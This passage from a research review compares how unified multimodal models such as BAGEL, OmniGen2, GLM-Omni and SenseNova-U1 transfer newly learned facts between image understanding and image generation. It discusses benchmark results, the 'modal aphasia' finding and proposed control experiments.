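Wang and colleagues found less transfer when they trained understanding and generation separately. They swapped the names within about 50 pairs of common objects. In one case, the model had to call a picture of a microwave oven a "rice cooker", or draw a rice cooker when asked for a microwave oven.

Training on pictures and names raised understanding scores to 0.62 in BAGEL and 0.56 in OmniGen2 but barely changed the images they generated. Training a third model, Show-o, to draw the swapped objects gave a generation score of 0.89 with little effect on understanding. When the researchers instead taught the models about 100 unfamiliar landmarks, people and organisms, training either ability had a small effect on the other.

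They also plotted how Show-o learned each task. Understanding rose to about 0.8 within a few thousand steps, while generation improved much more slowly and only later approached the same level. Each curve tracks training on its own task, so the later rise in generation shows that generation takes longer to learn, not that a change in understanding eventually spread to it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that understanding and generating images rely on distinct knowledge. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because it also reverses the direction of the fact, from picture to name in understanding and from name to picture in generation. Text edits often fail in reverse too, even though the same network handles both directions. BAGEL is also a special case because training it on one task destroyed its other ability. The researchers therefore mixed in ordinary data for both tasks, which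 may have kept reinforcing the old names.

Their benchmark has 646 questions, each answerable in words or with a picture. On world knowledge, BAGEL answered 88% correctly in text and 59% with images. It got both right for 52%, almost exactly what we would expect if the two kinds of success were unrelated (0.88 × 0.59 ≈ 0.52). The same holds for Ovis-U1 and OmniGen2. Knowing an answer in words thus did little to predict whether the model could draw it. This is some further evidence that most drawing failures come from the connection or from drawing itself, rather than from missing facts.

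### Facts taught only through pictures

Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite direction, from images to text, in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* They trained three models to generate images of 350 invented facts, such as the number on Arvenbrock's jersey. The captions never gave the number, so the models could learn it only from the images. The researchers then asked the models for the same facts in text.

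| Model | Correct in images (%) | Correct in text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4 | 8.9 |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0 | 14.6 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1 | 20.0 |

Only SenseNova-U1 did better in text than the 16.0% expected from guessing. It drew 88% of the jersey numbers correctly but stated none of them. Its clearest success in text was identifying the larger of two countries on a map, where it scored 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

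Such a gap can appear even without separate weights. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) taught two models to draw 600 invented faces by training only the language network, which also writes the answers. The models drew features such as hair colour accurately but described them barely better than chance, even though everything they had learned was in that network's weights.

Further training can improve access to such facts. Li and colleagues trained the models on worked examples for half of the invented subjects, in which the model draws the subject, looks at the drawing and answers a question about it. They asked about the other half in text alone. GLM-Omni's average accuracy rose from 14.6% to 26.9%. Its accuracy on the shapes of badges rose to 64%, where guessing would give 20%. The examples contained no answers about the second half of the subjects, so the answers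 must have come from what the model learned by drawing. Without training on the images in the examples, its average was 13.7%.

Letting the models draw before they answered helped further, raising GLM-Omni's average to 41.1% and its accuracy on jersey numbers from 0% to 36%. As when a model states that the apple is blue before drawing it, the model first expresses the fact in the form in which it learned it, then works from its own output.

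Larger training studies also find uneven transfer. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that visual understanding strongly helps generation, but generation does little for understanding, and that transfer depends on the concept. By contrast, *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) finds that the two help each other when their tasks need the same knowledge.

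### Stores, connections and habits

A weak connection between text and image stores best explains the results for newly learned facts. If the stores were completely separate, it would be hard to explain how BAGEL could draw objects it had only learned to name, or how GLM-Omni could answer questions about badges it had only learned to draw. Habits can't explain the failures with invented characters.

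The apple is a harder case because the model had already learned a colour for it. At least part of the tendency to draw red apples is probably stored in the image generator, which UniKE's edits never touch. In that sense a visual habit is a second store of the old fact, and the two explanations differ mainly in whether a clear enough signal would override the habit. The gains from written recall show that it sometimes does. BAGEL drew 63% of the requested attributes of invented characters after written reasoning, while the best overall score in UniKE was 28%. Visual habits may explain part of the difference, but the models, prompts and judges also differ.

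Two controls would help separate these explanations. The first is to ask an unedited model for a blue apple. If it reliably draws one, habit and lack of skill can't be the main obstacles, and the new colour must be getting lost before it reaches the generator. The second is to edit only the image generator until it draws blue apples, then ask in text what colour an apple is. In a loosely coupled model the answer should still be "red", because nothing flows back from the image generator to the language model.
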